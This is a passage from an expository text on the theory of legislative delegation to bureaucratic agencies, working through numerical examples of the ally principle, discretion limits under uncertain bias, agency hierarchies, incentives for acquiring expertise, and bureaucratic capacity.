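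When the bias rises to 0.44, the best list becomes 0.22, 0.66 and 0.887. The agency still has three options, but all of them are higher. The legislature has moved the options toward what a slightly more biased agency wants, whereas the ally principle would require it to give that agency less freedom. The number of options falls only when the bias passes 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3, and at each of those points the legislature drops the highest one. If discretion is measured by the variance of the agency's decisions, it can even rise with bias. With three possible situations, for example, the variance increases slightly as the bias goes from 0.3 to 0.4.

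The best list includes some policies that the legislature would never want. With a bias of 0.25, its highest option is 1.083, even though the legislature never wants more than 1. If the top option were 1, the agency would find it attractive when the legislature wanted 2/3, so the law sets the top option slightly too high to be attractive in that case. Anesi and Seidmann suggest that academic tenure may work this way. A university obliges a dean to offer good candidates overly generous terms so that the dean will dismiss the bad ones instead of keeping everybody.

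This failure concerns how much discretion to give an agent, and the ally principle's advice about whom to appoint still holds. In Anesi and Seidmann's model, a less biased agent never leaves the legislature worse off. With four situations, a smaller bias makes the legislature strictly better off anywhere between 1/6 and 2/3. Below 1/6 it already gets the policy it wants every time, and above 2/3 delegation isn't worthwhile. Its expected loss is 0.042 with a bias of 0.4 and 0.054 with a bias of 0.44. As the number of possible situations grows, the best list also approaches the unbroken range of the continuous model, so the exceptions should matter most where an agency sorts cases into a few clear types.

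The uncertainty principle is less secure. In the 2009 version of their paper, Anesi and Seidmann report that it depends on the situations being equally likely, and that extra risk makes delegation less valuable in a three-state example. Such a case is fairly easy to construct. Suppose the legislature wants −1 or 1 with equal chances, and the agency has a bias of 1. A law permitting only −1 and 1 gives the legislature its ideal policy every time, so it avoids the expected loss of 1 from acting alone.

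Now suppose the lower case splits into −1.2 and −0.8, each with a probability of one-quarter. The legislature's loss from acting alone rises slightly, to 1.02. But at −0.8 the agency wants 0.2, and under the old law it would choose 1. The legislature does best by permitting −0.8 and 1.2, which gives an average loss of 0.06, so delegation now reduces its loss by 0.96. The added uncertainty makes the legislature's own guess worse, but it also creates a case in which the agency is harder to control, and here the second effect is larger.

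### When a less expert agent does better

Whether a legislature should choose the better-informed of two equally biased agents, as common sense suggests, depends on what it means for an agent to know less.

Bendor and Meirowitz model an amateur as someone who learns the shock with probability λ and otherwise knows no more than the legislature does. The legislature's expected loss from fully delegating to an amateur with bias a is a² + (1 − λ)σ². This loss falls as λ rises, so the legislature has reason to prefer such an amateur to an expert only if the amateur is less biased. For example, when σ² is 1/3, an amateur with a bias of 0.1 is better for the legislature than a complete expert with a bias of 0.4 as long as λ is above 0.55.

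Anesi and Seidmann instead consider an amateur who can't tell certain situations apart. In the earlier example with four possible policies and a bias of 0.4, suppose the amateur can't distinguish situations that call for 0 from those that call for 1/3. The legislature then does best to permit only 0.233 and 0.9. The amateur chooses 0.233 in the two situations it confuses and 0.9 in the other two. The legislature's expected loss is 0.032, about a quarter less than the 0.042 with the expert.

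The expert's extra knowledge is a problem for the legislature. An expert who was given the amateur's list and recognised the case where the legislature wants 1/3 would want 0.733 and choose 0.9. To prevent this, the legislature has to offer an intermediate option of 0.6, which is still well above 1/3. The amateur sees only an average of two cases and is less tempted by the high option, so the legislature doesn't have to offer 0.6.

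This also holds in the standard continuous model, where Maxim Ivanov showed in 2010 that some amateur beats the expert whenever delegation is worthwhile at all. With R = 1 and a bias of 0.4, a full expert under the best limit causes an expected loss of 0.117. Suppose instead that the agent knows only whether the shock is positive or negative, and the law permits only the policies −0.5 and 0.5. The agent then does best to choose the policy that offsets the shock, so outcomes are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 and the expected loss is 0.083.

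Sometimes the agent also prefers to be less informed. With four cases and a bias between 1/2 and 2/3, both sides do better if the agent can't tell the two lowest cases apart, because the legislature can then offer a list that suits both of them. Anesi and Seidmann compare this to a defence lawyer who must tell the court if a client intends to commit perjury. The lawyer avoids asking overly detailed questions, and the client prefers this too.

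One application of the result is to political appointments. After Hurricane Katrina, many people complained that governments were choosing officials for loyalty over competence. Research has also found that political appointees tend to be less expert than career civil servants. That evidence doesn't prove that anyone traded competence for loyalty, since a principal might prefer the less expert candidate even when both are equally loyal.

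As an explanation of actual appointments, though, this argument requires strong assumptions. The legislature has to know exactly which situations the appointee confuses and write the law around them, and only some kinds of ignorance help. With three possible cases, an agent who can't tell the lowest from the highest is never worth delegating to. The expert is also the better choice when its bias is small enough. Most incompetence is presumably the ordinary kind that Bendor and Meirowitz model, which only makes outcomes worse.

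### Delegating out of concern for the agent

All these models assume that the legislature cares about the outcome and not about whether the agency is happy with it. Simpkins (2022), in *Essays on Delegation and Voter Preferences*, compares delegation to an expert with delegation out of altruism. A decision maker who delegates for expertise is more likely to choose someone who agrees with them, while an altruistic decision maker is more willing to delegate to people they disagree with.

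For example, suppose a woman is choosing dinner for herself and a friend, and cares equally about both of them. Pizza is worth 0.2 more to her than tacos. To the friend, pizza is either 1 better or 1 worse, and only the friend knows which. Let π be the chance that the friend wants pizza. If the woman orders pizza, their average expected gain over tacos is π − 0.4. If she lets the friend choose, it is 0.6π, which is higher by 0.4(1 − π).

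When she is 90 percent sure that they agree, letting the friend choose gains only 0.04, because the friend would probably have picked pizza too. When the chance of agreement is 50 percent, it gains 0.2. Below 40 percent, she would order tacos without asking, so the gain shrinks again as the chance falls further. She doesn't know what the friend wants, and the friend's disagreement is a reason to let the friend's wishes decide.

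Legislatures may sometimes delegate for this reason, as when a national parliament leaves a land-use question to the town whose residents will live with the answer. Such a law is not evidence that the parliament trusts the town's technical judgement. A test of the ally principle that mixed these laws with delegations to expert agencies would tend to understate how much agreement matters when legislatures delegate to gain expertise.

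## Agencies whose goals are unknown or mixed

The formula d = R − a requires the legislature to know the agency's bias exactly, but Congress can't know who will be setting water standards under the Clean Water Act in twenty years or what they will want. The formula also treats the agency as one person with one ideal point, although the president chooses a real agency's head but not its career staff. Uncertainty about an agency's bias mostly strengthens the case for limits. The split between head and staff is a bigger problem for the theory, because it can make the like-minded appointee the wrong choice.

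### When the legislature does not know the bias

Suppose, as before, that losses are quadratic and the shock is uniform between −R and R. The agency's bias is at least zero and less than R, and the legislature knows only how likely each value is. The law caps policy at c and, as with a known upward bias, needs no lower limit.

For a known bias a, the slope of the legislature's expected loss is half what it was in the model with d, because only one end of the permitted range moves:

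L′(c) = [a² − (R − c)²] / 2R

A legislature that doesn't know a has to average this slope over the values a might take. The only change is that the expected value of a², written E[a²], replaces a². The slope is then zero at

c = R − √E[a²]

The expected squared bias equals the square of the average bias plus the variance of the bias, so that variance tightens the cap just as bias itself does.

Let R = 1. An agency with a known bias of 0.18 gets a cap of 0.82. Suppose a second agency has a 90 percent chance of a bias of 0.1 and a 10 percent chance of a bias of 0.9. Its average bias is also 0.18, but its expected squared bias is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. The square root of that is 0.3, so the best cap is 1 − 0.3 = 0.70. The second agency gets less discretion even though it has a 90 percent chance of being the closer ally.

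The rare bad agency matters this much because losses are squared. With the cap at 0.70, the legislature's expected loss is 0.056, and about four-fifths of that comes from the one case in ten where the bias is 0.9. Choosing the right cap helps little, since a cap of 0.82 would raise the loss only to 0.058. The legislature would gain more from knowing which agency it faced, because it could then set the cap at 0.9 or 0.1 as appropriate and reduce its expected loss to 0.041.

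The tighter cap also restricts agencies that would not have misused a looser one. Armstrong (1995), in *Delegation and Discretion*, compares this to a speed limit, which restrains reckless drivers but also stops careful ones from going fast when the road is clear. He suggests that a principal might consult several agents and average their recommendations. If two agencies drawn independently from the mixed pool both gave honest advice, their average bias would have half the variance of a single agency's, and the cap could rise from 0.70 to 0.75. But an agency has a reason to exaggerate if it knows its advice will count for only half.

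The law could try to make agencies reveal their type by offering two mandates with different permitted policies and having each agency pick one before it learns the shock. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias*, shows that a single cap for all agencies is as good as any menu of mandates if the shock is uniform, losses are quadratic or steeper, and no bias is negative. This holds whatever the distribution of those biases.

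When losses are less steep, a menu does help, though the gain can be tiny. Suppose the legislature's preferred policy is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the agency's bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4, and each side's loss is the distance between the policy and its ideal. The best single cap is 0.75. In a variation on one of Tanner's examples, the law instead offers a choice of two mandates. The moderate one permits policies from 0.4 to 0.74, and the extreme one permits 0.1 to 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.75, with a gap in between. The more biased agency takes the moderate mandate, because it would often want a policy in the gap and would rarely want one below 0.4. The less biased agency values those low policies enough to accept the gap. The menu therefore lowers the more biased agency's cap from 0.75 to 0.74, and the legislature's expected loss falls by less than 0.001.

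With quadratic losses, a gap hurts the legislature as much as it hurts the agency, and there is nothing left to gain.

### When the agency could lean either way

A future president might want stricter or looser pollution limits than Congress does. Laussel and Long (2019) study this kind of uncertainty in *Tying the Politicians’ Hands*. In their model, the median voter writes a constitution, and an elected politician later chooses policy within its rules. Only the politician knows the state of the world and his own ideal point.

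In the notation used so far, the shock is uniform between −R and R, and the politician's bias is uniform between −t and t, with t smaller than R. On average he agrees with the voter. Even so, the voter should set both a cap and a floor, at

R − t/2 and −(R − t/2)

The permitted interval therefore has a width of 2R − t. It widens as R rises, which Laussel and Long call the *state-uncertainty principle*, and narrows as t rises, which they call the *bias-uncertainty principle*. A legislature thus has reason to give a regulator more discretion when the industry is new and poorly understood, and less when an approaching election could put either party in charge of the regulator.

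With R = 1 and t = 0.5, the politician may choose anything between −0.75 and 0.75. The voter's expected loss is 0.066, compared with 0.083 if the politician had no limits. A politician with a known bias of 0.5 would have an upper limit of 0.5 and no lower limit.

The cap in this model is a little looser than the value of about 0.71 given by R − √E[a²]. A politician who leans strongly downward never reaches the cap, so the voter can ignore him when setting the cap and rely on the floor to limit him.

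Canadian rules on retirement accounts set both a minimum and a maximum on what a pensioner may withdraw each year, as if to guard against a future self who might spend too much or too little. Germany's constitution caps the federal structural deficit at 0.35 percent of GDP, with an exception for emergencies, presumably because its drafters were confident that governments tend to borrow too much. Laussel and Long expect the limits to become lopsided in such cases, but they don't solve that version of the model.

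If the law allows no intermediate limits, the voter should delegate when E[a²] is less than σ², the same test as for a known bias.

The formulas depend on uniform distributions, quadratic losses and a politician who doesn't worry about re-election, but the idea that less reliable agents should get less discretion is more general. Armstrong calls one agent more reliable than another if, in every state of the world, its preferred policy is more likely to be close to the principal's. He shows, for a broad class of preferences and distributions, that the more reliable agent should get the wider interval. He assumes that the law permits an interval and doesn't prove that an interval is best. This ranking can't compare the agency with a known bias of 0.18 to the mixed one, which is usually closer to the legislature but occasionally much further away. Ranking those two requires knowing how much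 the legislature minds a policy far from the one it prefers.

Armstrong is more doubtful about the state-uncertainty principle, the idea that a more variable environment calls for more discretion. He could find no general result supporting it without strong assumptions about how the agent behaves and what the principal wants.

The legislature may also know which policy an agency most prefers but not what the agency will choose if the law forbids that policy. This hardly matters on a single line, because an agency that wants to go past the cap will stop at the cap. It can matter a lot with two dimensions, because an agency that can't have its favourite combination of strictness and deadline might compromise on strictness or on the deadline, and the legislature may not know which.

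Alonso, Gan and Hu (2025), in *Robust Delegation*, consider a principal in this situation who judges each rule by the worst choice the agent might make under it. In one of their examples, policy is a point in a disk. The agent wants to move from the centre to a point that depends on the state, and the principal wants to go only a fraction λ of the way. If the principal knew that the agent would choose the permitted point nearest to the one it wants, the best rule would be a smaller disk. A principal who doesn't know this should give no discretion when λ is below one-half and complete discretion when it is above. Uncertainty about what the agent would choose when its preferred point isn't permitted can therefore increase discretion as well as reduce it. This result depends on the principal's extreme caution.

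### A head and a staff

The civil service hires most officials through examinations and qualifications, and protects them from dismissal for their politics. An agency head therefore inherits a staff with views of its own. Jinhee Jo built a model of delegation to such an agency, first set out in Jo (2010), in *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure*, and later published in Jo and Rothenberg (2014), in *The Importance of Bureaucratic Hierarchy*. The agency has just two members, a boss and a subordinate, and both know the shock. The game runs as follows:

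1. The legislature either sets policy itself or hands the decision to an agency without limits.
2. The subordinate sets an initial policy.
3. The boss accepts it, or pays a fixed cost to replace it with any other policy.

The cost stands for the time and effort of reopening a decision. With a quadratic loss and a cost of 0.16, the boss will accept any outcome within 0.4 of his ideal point, because correcting so small a miss isn't worth the effort. We call this distance the boss's tolerance.

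If the subordinate's ideal point is within 0.4 of the boss's, the subordinate gets exactly the outcome he wants. If it is further away, he picks the policy whose outcome is just close enough for the boss to accept. The boss never overrules him, but the threat of being overruled still affects the result.

Suppose the legislature is at 0 and the staff is at −0.6. A boss at 0 produces an outcome of −0.4, because the staff moves policy as far toward its own position as he will tolerate. A boss at 0.4 produces an outcome of 0. The legislature should therefore appoint someone who disagrees with it in the opposite direction from the staff, which Jo calls *overshooting*.

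The ally principle can also fail when the legislature chooses between whole agencies. Suppose the legislature's ideal point is 0, and one agency has a boss at 0.1 and a staff at 0.2, while another has a boss at 0.4 and a staff at −0.5. The first agency's boss and staff are both closer to the legislature than the second's, but the first agency produces an outcome of 0.2 and the second produces exactly 0.

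When the second agency has unlimited discretion, it can be described as having an ideal point of 0, and the legislature as choosing its closest ally. This description fails once the law restricts the agency's options. Suppose a staff at 0 works for a boss at 1, and overruling the staff costs the boss 0.8. If the law permits only 0 and 0.5, the outcome is 0, because the boss would gain only 0.75 by moving it to 0.5. If the law permits only 0.5 and 1, the outcome is 0.5. But if it permits only 0 and 1, the boss gains 1 by overruling the staff, so the outcome is 1. The agency therefore picks 0 over 0.5, 0.5 over 1, and 1 over 0, which no single ideal point could explain. This means the best limit on discretion can't be calculated by putting the agency's usual outcome into d = R − a. Jo leaves for later work the question of how much discretion to give such an agency.

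The model also conflicts with a step in Epstein and O'Halloran's argument, in which the president appoints an agency head who shares his views. If the tolerance is again 0.4, a president at 0.5 who faces a staff at −0.6 would do better with a head at 0.9 than with one at 0.5. A legislature that inferred the president's views from his appointee's would think him more extreme than he is.

A legislature closer to the agency head also does not necessarily delegate more. If σ² is 1/3, a legislature at 0 delegates to the agency with a boss at 0.4 and a staff at −0.5, because that agency produces an outcome of 0. A legislature at 0.7 is closer to the boss, but it keeps the decision because its loss from delegating would be 0.49, which is greater than σ².

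Sometimes the boss's views make no difference to the outcome. If the staff is at 0.1, every boss between −0.3 and 0.5 produces an outcome of 0.1, so a new president can replace the head of such an agency without changing policy. Making civil servants easier to overrule would give the boss more influence, but a legislature might not want that. When the boss and the staff are on opposite sides of the legislature, some level of difficulty above zero in overruling the staff gives the legislature exactly the outcome it wants.

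### How the boss overrules the staff

These results depend on the cost of correction being fixed. Jo also considers a cost that grows with the size of the correction, in which case the boss loses all influence. Suppose the boss is at 0.5, the staff is at −0.5, and the cost is the square of the distance the boss moves the policy. The boss moves it halfway to what he wants. The staff foresees this and starts with a policy that would produce −1.5, which the boss corrects to −0.5. The legislature should therefore pick the agency with the closest staff, whoever runs it. The ally principle then holds for the staff, who are the hardest people to replace.

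In another version, the cost is fixed, but the boss notices what the staff has done only some of the time. Suppose again that the boss is at 0.4 and the staff at −0.5, and that the boss notices a quarter of the time. If the staff compromises on 0, it loses 0.25 for certain. If it sets the policy it wants, it loses 0.81 when the boss notices and nothing otherwise, an average of about 0.20. The staff therefore sets the policy it wants. The legislature now gets −0.5 three-quarters of the time and 0.4 the rest, for an expected loss of 0.23 instead of 0. When every available agency has a boss and staff this far apart, the legislature should want both of them as close to itself as possible, so the ally principle fully applies again.

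Nobody can observe the boss's tolerance directly, but a legislature that misjudges it when overshooting may not lose very much. Suppose the staff is at −0.6 and the tolerance is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6. A boss at 0.4 produces an outcome of 0.2 or −0.2, with a loss of 0.04 either way. A boss at 0 produces −0.2 or −0.6, with an average loss of 0.20. The legislature therefore does better with the boss who disagrees with it, even when it is quite unsure how firmly the boss will control the staff.

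## Agencies that must be given a reason to acquire expertise

Before the Environmental Protection Agency can judge what the best wastewater process would achieve, its staff have to study plants and run tests, and they may not do that work. If an agency decides for itself whether to acquire expertise, having policy preferences close to the legislature's can be a drawback, because a close ally may be fairly content to let the legislature choose a policy without that expertise.

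### An ally with too little to gain

Suppose an agency can learn the policy shock, but doing so adds c to its quadratic loss. If it learns the shock, it may choose any policy. Otherwise, the legislature sets p = 0.

As in the basic model, the agency expects to lose a² + σ² under the legislature's policy and nothing as an expert with full discretion, so it learns when

a² + σ² ≥ c

Let σ² be 1/3, and suppose the effort of learning lowers an agency's payoff by 0.40. A perfect ally would gain only 0.333 from learning, so it stays ignorant and the legislature loses 0.333. An agency with a bias of 0.258 gains 0.067 + 0.333 = 0.40, which is just enough for it to learn. It then produces an outcome of 0.258, and the legislature's loss falls to 0.067. The biased agency has more reason to take over than the ally because it suffers from the legislature's different target as well as from the shock.

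This result depends on the legislature making the decision when the agency is uninformed. If the agency made the decision, it would set p = a and lose σ² whatever its bias. Learning would then be worth 0.333 to every agency, so none would give up 0.40 to learn.

The fallback is credible because a legislature does better to set policy itself when the agency is ignorant. But the legislature has to be able to tell whether the agency is ignorant, perhaps by demanding the evidence behind a proposed rule. In *Benefiting from Bias*, Ball and Gao (2024) credit Li (2001) and Gerardi and Yariv (2008) with showing that an unattractive default can encourage people to acquire information.

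### Slackers and zealots

*Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) presents the best-known model of how a legislature gets expert officials. The model covers expertise that is worth most inside government, such as knowledge of an agency's records and the fine points of its policies. An official who acquires this expertise faces what economists call a *hold-up problem*, because he must make the effort first and may then lose the job or the freedom that would have made it worthwhile.

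Some officials, the *zealots*, care about policy. The others, the *slackers*, care only about pay and effort. Each official knows which he is, and the legislature knows only the share of zealots, z. There are two periods, each with its own shock:

1. The legislature sets the discretion D₁ of a new official, who may choose any policy between −D₁ and D₁.
2. The official decides whether to pay c to become an expert. An expert learns the shock in each period before choosing policy.
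3. The official chooses a policy, then decides whether to stay or leave for a private job that pays k more.
4. If he wants to stay, he keeps the job with probability s, which measures the security of his tenure. The legislature then sets his second-period discretion, knowing whether he is an expert. Otherwise a new official replaces him and receives D₁.

The legislature cannot bind itself in advance, so each grant of discretion must be the one it prefers at the time. It gives none to an official it knows to be ignorant, because he would only use it to move policy towards his own ideal point. It gives an experienced expert discretion D₂. A new official might be a zealot who will learn or a slacker who won't, so his discretion, D₁, is no larger than D₂ and usually smaller.

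Slackers never learn, and they leave after one period because the private job pays more. Zealots may do otherwise. Let V(D) be a zealot's expected policy loss when he is an expert with discretion D, and U(D) his loss when he is ignorant. If a new official replaces him, he still cares about policy, and expects to lose N = zV(D₁) + (1 − z)U(D₁). He learns and tries to stay when

[U(D₁) − V(D₁)] + s[N − V(D₂) − k] ≥ c

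The first bracket is what expertise is worth to him in the first period. The second is what he gains by keeping control of policy later, minus the pay he gives up.

The legislature must also prefer this arrangement to having no experts. Let M be its expected loss per period with a new official, E its loss with an experienced expert, and L₀ its loss from a fixed policy. An experienced expert holds the job in the second period with probability zs, so the legislature's condition is

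(2 − zs)M + zsE < 2L₀

If both conditions hold, the legislature's best equilibrium is what Gailmard and Patty call *politicized competence*, in which zealots acquire expertise and stay. If either fails, the result is what they call, after Daniel Carpenter, a *regime of clerkship*, in which no one acquires expertise or gets any discretion, and everyone leaves after one period.

Suppose, for example, that the shock is uniform between −1 and 1 and that losses equal distance, as in the model. Half of new officials are zealots, with a bias of 0.5. Learning lowers an official's payoff by 0.3, and staying in government means giving up 0.02 in pay. The legislature gives an experienced expert the usual discretion of R − a = 0.5 and a new official 0.25.

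Learning reduces a new zealot's policy loss from 0.531 to 0.406, but this saving of 0.125 is less than the cost of learning if he serves only one period. Gailmard and Patty assume a higher cost, at which no grant lasting a single period would be enough. In the second period, he expects to lose 0.25 if he stays and 0.469 if someone new takes over. The difference, minus the lost pay, is a further gain of 0.199. If he is sure to keep the job, his total gain is 0.324, which is enough to make him learn. He will still learn as long as his chance of keeping it is at least about 88 percent. With secure tenure, the legislature's loss over the two periods is 0.89, compared with 1 under a fixed policy.

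Job security therefore helps retain competent people, and without it people may never become competent. In the United States, a series of executive orders established it in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The Pendleton Act of 1883, which often gets the credit, only created a framework.

Too many zealots can also prevent expertise, because it is a public good among them and each would prefer that another supply it. If their share in the example rises to 90 percent, a zealot who leaves will probably have a zealous successor, so he gains little by staying. His total gain falls to 0.254, and he no longer acquires expertise.

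For a given grant of discretion, a more biased zealot has more to gain from controlling policy. But the legislature gives him less discretion, and none beyond some level of bias. A regime of clerkship also results when the subject involves little uncertainty, because there is then little worth learning.

### Why the legislature cannot have neutral experts

The reformers who designed the American civil service hoped for *neutral competence*, in which experts give unbiased advice and then faithfully carry out whatever elected politicians choose. An expert slacker would fit this description because he has no policy goal of his own. He would be willing to offset the shock and deliver exactly the outcome the legislature wanted.

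In Gailmard and Patty's model, a slacker has no reason to become an expert. Learning costs him c, leaves his outside wage unchanged, and brings him discretion that he doesn't value. Raising government pay above private pay would persuade him to stay, but he still wouldn't learn. The legislature can therefore get expertise only from bureaucrats who have policy goals of their own.

Gailmard and Patty rule out a bonus for expertise, partly because the American civil service has made little use of such incentives. They also point out that a legislature can't pay for learning that it can't observe. Discretion still works as an incentive in that case, since the only officials who stay are zealots who have learned, and the legislature is glad to give them discretion. Only zealots value discretion, and they can use it well only if they have become experts.

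Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016), in *Public Sector Personnel Economics*, add wages and promotions to this account, and their main example quantifies the value of discretion to an official. The effort needed to reach the promotion standard lowers his utility by 0.20, while promotion raises his pay by only 0.07. A slacker therefore remains a clerk, but a zealot also expects about 0.13 in satisfaction from making policy, which makes up the difference.

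The claim that slackers never learn holds only if the skill has little value outside government. Bank examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency acquire skills that banks will pay for. Cameron and colleagues expect slackers in such agencies to train and then leave, while zealots stay for less money. In 2011, 8.7 percent of that office's employees left, compared with 4.6 percent at the Treasury bureau that handles the public debt, where employees' skills are harder to sell. The difference fits the theory, but it comes from only two bureaus, and the departure rates don't distinguish zealots from slackers.

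In their later book *Learning While Governing* (2013), Gailmard and Patty dispute the assumption that officials already have expertise when they take the job. The book covers the civil service, how agencies share information with politicians, and how they get information from the industries they regulate.

### Granting more than an expert would need

Once an agency has learned, it can't recover the cost, so the legislature may be tempted to take back some of the discretion that persuaded the agency to learn. In the first example, with quadratic losses and a learning cost of 0.40, the best limit for an agency with a bias of 0.3 would be d = R − a = 0.7 if the agency were already an expert. But an agency that expects a limit of 0.7 gains only 0.387 from learning, so it doesn't learn.

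The agency learns if the limit is at least 0.78. At 0.78, the legislature's loss is 0.073, only slightly more than the 0.072 it would lose with an expert at the ideal limit, and well below the 0.333 it would lose with no expert. But once the agency has learned, the legislature would prefer to lower the limit to 0.7, and an agency that foresees this won't learn.

A 2004 draft of Gailmard and Patty's *Slackers and Zealots* describes this danger as a second hold-up problem. Tenure protects an official's job but doesn't stop a politician from redirecting the official's expertise to purposes the official dislikes. Procedures that restrict how an agency may use what it knows can discourage learning in the same way. The draft observes that making an official dictator of his policy area for a year would certainly motivate him to study it, but would give away more control than necessary. It also suggests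 that when a bureaucracy is too large for politicians to control fully, officials have some discretion by default and therefore a reason to learn.

In the published version, Gailmard and Patty argue that the power to make binding promises would not help the legislature. That is right when both of their conditions hold, because the grants the legislature prefers are already enough, but it isn't right in general. In the example where 90 percent of officials were zealots, nobody learned when experienced experts received a limit of 0.5. A binding promise of 0.6 would raise a zealot's total gain to 0.301, just above the cost of 0.3, and would increase the legislature's loss from each such expert by less than 0.003.

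Ball and Gao study a principal who can control an agent only by committing in advance to which policies are permitted. The agent chooses how much effort to put into research, and more effort makes success more likely. The principal sees neither the effort nor the result. When the agent's bias is small, the best cap on policy is higher than it would be for an agent who was already informed, because being able to act on extreme findings makes research more attractive.

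The best rule also has a gap in the middle of the permitted policies, because it forbids the policy an uninformed agent would most like to choose and those close to it. An agent whose research fails then has to settle for a policy he likes less, so he tries harder to make the research succeed.

### Why a small bias can help

The gap in the permitted policies explains why Ball and Gao's principal may prefer a slightly biased agent to one who shares all her goals. Suppose the policy she wants is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Without information, she and an unbiased agent would both choose 0.5. If she forbids everything between 0.4 and 0.6, an unbiased agent who has learned nothing chooses 0.4 or 0.6, which is equally bad for both of them.

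If the agent instead has a bias of 0.04 and all the permitted policies move up by 0.04, the gap runs from 0.44 to 0.64. His uninformed favourite is 0.54, in the middle of the gap, so he has the same incentive to do research as the unbiased agent. If research fails, he is indifferent between the two ends, and by assumption he chooses 0.44, the one she prefers. This is closer to her favourite of 0.5 than the unbiased agent's choice would be, so her loss is 0.0064 lower. When research succeeds, his bias adds 0.0016 to her loss. The biased agent is therefore better for her as long as research succeeds less than 80 percent of the time.

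This doesn't justify choosing a strongly biased agent. In Ball and Gao's main example, the best bias is never more than about 0.045, while delegating to an informed agent is worthwhile for biases up to 0.5. Bias helps only when research takes little enough effort that the principal would want a gap even with an unbiased agent. When agents are already informed, the principal wants the least biased one available.

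### When disagreement discourages effort

An official who expects his superiors to reject his work may not do it. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole argued in 1997 that a superior who interferes more can reduce a subordinate's effort. Cameron and colleagues find that this effect depends on how much the superior and subordinate disagree.

In one model, a manager looks for a policy project and recommends it to his boss, a political appointee. She may also get an independent review, which can reveal whether the project is good for her. If the two usually agree, she accepts the recommendation unless a review shows that the project is bad for her. Reviews can then only hurt the manager, so he works less when a review is more likely. If they usually disagree, she rejects the recommendation unless a review supports it. A review is then his only chance of approval, so he works more when one is more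 likely.

The boss also decides how often to review and how much expertise to require for promotion. The table applies the formulas from Cameron and colleagues to the numbers in their example, for an agency whose skills have no outside value. The first column gives the chance that a project the manager likes is also good for the boss.

| Chance of agreement | Chance of review | Expertise required | Chance the manager finds a project he likes |
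|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.67 | 0.33 | 2.7 | 0.59 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 3.8 | 0.96 |

Expertise increases with agreement here, whereas it decreased with agreement in the 0.258 example. The boss has little use for a skilled manager whose projects she will mostly reject, so she doesn't pay for the skill. In the earlier example, the legislature let an expert agency do whatever it liked, so disagreement didn't reduce the value of learning.

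Cameron and de Figueiredo (2020), in *Quitting in Protest*, model a president who must approve any change to an existing policy. An official who wants to move policy in the opposite direction makes no effort, because the president would reject every proposal the official preferred to the status quo. Officials on the president's side make more effort the further they are from the status quo, up to a point. Suppose only officials can draft proposals, the status quo is 0 and the president wants 0.75. An official who also wants 0.75 succeeds with probability 0.375 and brings policy an average of 0.28 closer to the president's goal. One who wants 1 succeeds half the time, but the average gain falls to 0.25, so the most valuable official is a zealot who shares the president's goal.

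When presidents can also draft and impose policy themselves, some zealots quit to avoid carrying out policies they detest. The most extreme opponents may stay, because they have the most to gain from a friendlier president later. As power alternates between the parties, moderate zealots leave, and agencies end up with extremists and slackers. A sitting president loses little from these departures, which mainly harm later presidents. Studies that Cameron and de Figueiredo cite find that more officials leave after a change of party, particularly senior ones and those who disagree most with the new president. This fits the idea that disagreement drives people out, but gives less support to the prediction that the most extreme opponents will wait.

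### Whether the ally principle survives

None of these models shows that a legislature should prefer the more distant of two equally expert agents. In the 0.258 example, an ally who already knew the shock would reduce the legislature's loss to zero. The legislature does better with the biased agency only because the ally doesn't learn the shock. This restricts the ally principle without refuting it, since the basic model assumed equal expertise when it compared agencies. The restriction matters in practice because a legislature often has to choose an agency before anyone has acquired expertise, and its choice affects who does.

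Gailmard and Patty's result about neutral competence shows that experts must care about policy. They can do so and still agree with the legislature, so the result is not evidence against allies. Gailmard and Patty note that neutral competence would be possible if zealots shared the legislature's goals completely, though they consider such harmony exceptional. In the numerical version with equal shares of zealots and slackers, a zealot with no bias gains 0.73 from learning, after the loss of pay, while one with a bias of 0.5 gains 0.324. The unbiased zealot has a stronger incentive to learn because the legislature trusts him with more discretion.

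The exception in the opening example is also fairly narrow. Distance helps only when the cost of learning is between σ² and 2σ², or 0.333 and 0.667 in the example. A perfect ally learns without encouragement if the cost is lower, and if it is higher, an agency biased enough to learn is too biased to be worth full delegation. Greater uncertainty can also remove the problem, because it gives the ally more to gain from learning.

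Within that range, the best amount of discretion jumps from none to complete as bias rises, then declines, consistent with the ally principle. At a cost of 0.40, an agency with a bias below 0.258 should get no discretion, because it won't acquire expertise. An agency at 0.258 should get complete discretion, while one at 0.3 should be limited to 0.78 and one at 0.4 to 0.6.

A legislature could also subsidize the ally directly. The perfect ally's gain from learning is 0.067 less than the cost, so a subsidy of that size would be enough if the legislature could verify that the ally had learned. The legislature loses the same amount through the policy of an agency with a bias of 0.258. Choosing the biased agency means accepting a worse policy instead of spending money to get expertise, so a legislature that would rather spend the money should subsidize the ally.

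The legislature could instead threaten to set policy at 0.258 rather than 0 if the ally remained ignorant. The ally would then expect to lose 0.40 by not learning, so it would learn, and the legislature would get its ideal outcome without having to carry out the threat. But the ally would have to believe that the legislature would choose a policy the legislature itself didn't want. With a biased agency, the legislature doesn't need to bluff, because the agency already dislikes the policy the legislature wants.

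## Weak capacity in agencies and legislatures

An agency may fail to carry out a policy that it knows would work, and a legislature may lack the staff to write what it wants from an agency into law. The models discussed so far exclude both problems by assuming that agencies carry out any policy exactly and that legislatures can set any limit without effort. Dropping these assumptions changes how much discretion a legislature should grant, sometimes in the opposite direction from the ally principle.

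### Agencies that miss their target

In *Bureaucratic Capacity and Legislative Performance*, Huber and McCarty define capacity as the likelihood that officials' actions produce the results they intend. They describe a pension official who sets clear rules but whose subordinates favour some applicants, refuse others who qualify, or don't come to work.

In their model, the agency and the politicians are equally well informed, so expertise plays no part. The agency aims at an outcome y, and the result is y plus or minus a random error. Errors average zero, small ones are more likely than large ones, and the largest possible error is Ω. The variance of the error is Ω²/6, so a high Ω means low capacity. Politicians see the result but not the aim, so they can punish an agency that tried to obey the law and missed, and they can't punish one that tried to disobey but complied by luck.

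To keep the arithmetic short, leave out the chance that a court or the president replaces the result. Let F be the penalty for an unlawful result multiplied by the chance of being caught. The agency, which has a bias of a, then expects to lose

(y − a)² + Ω²/6 + F × (probability that the result breaks the law)

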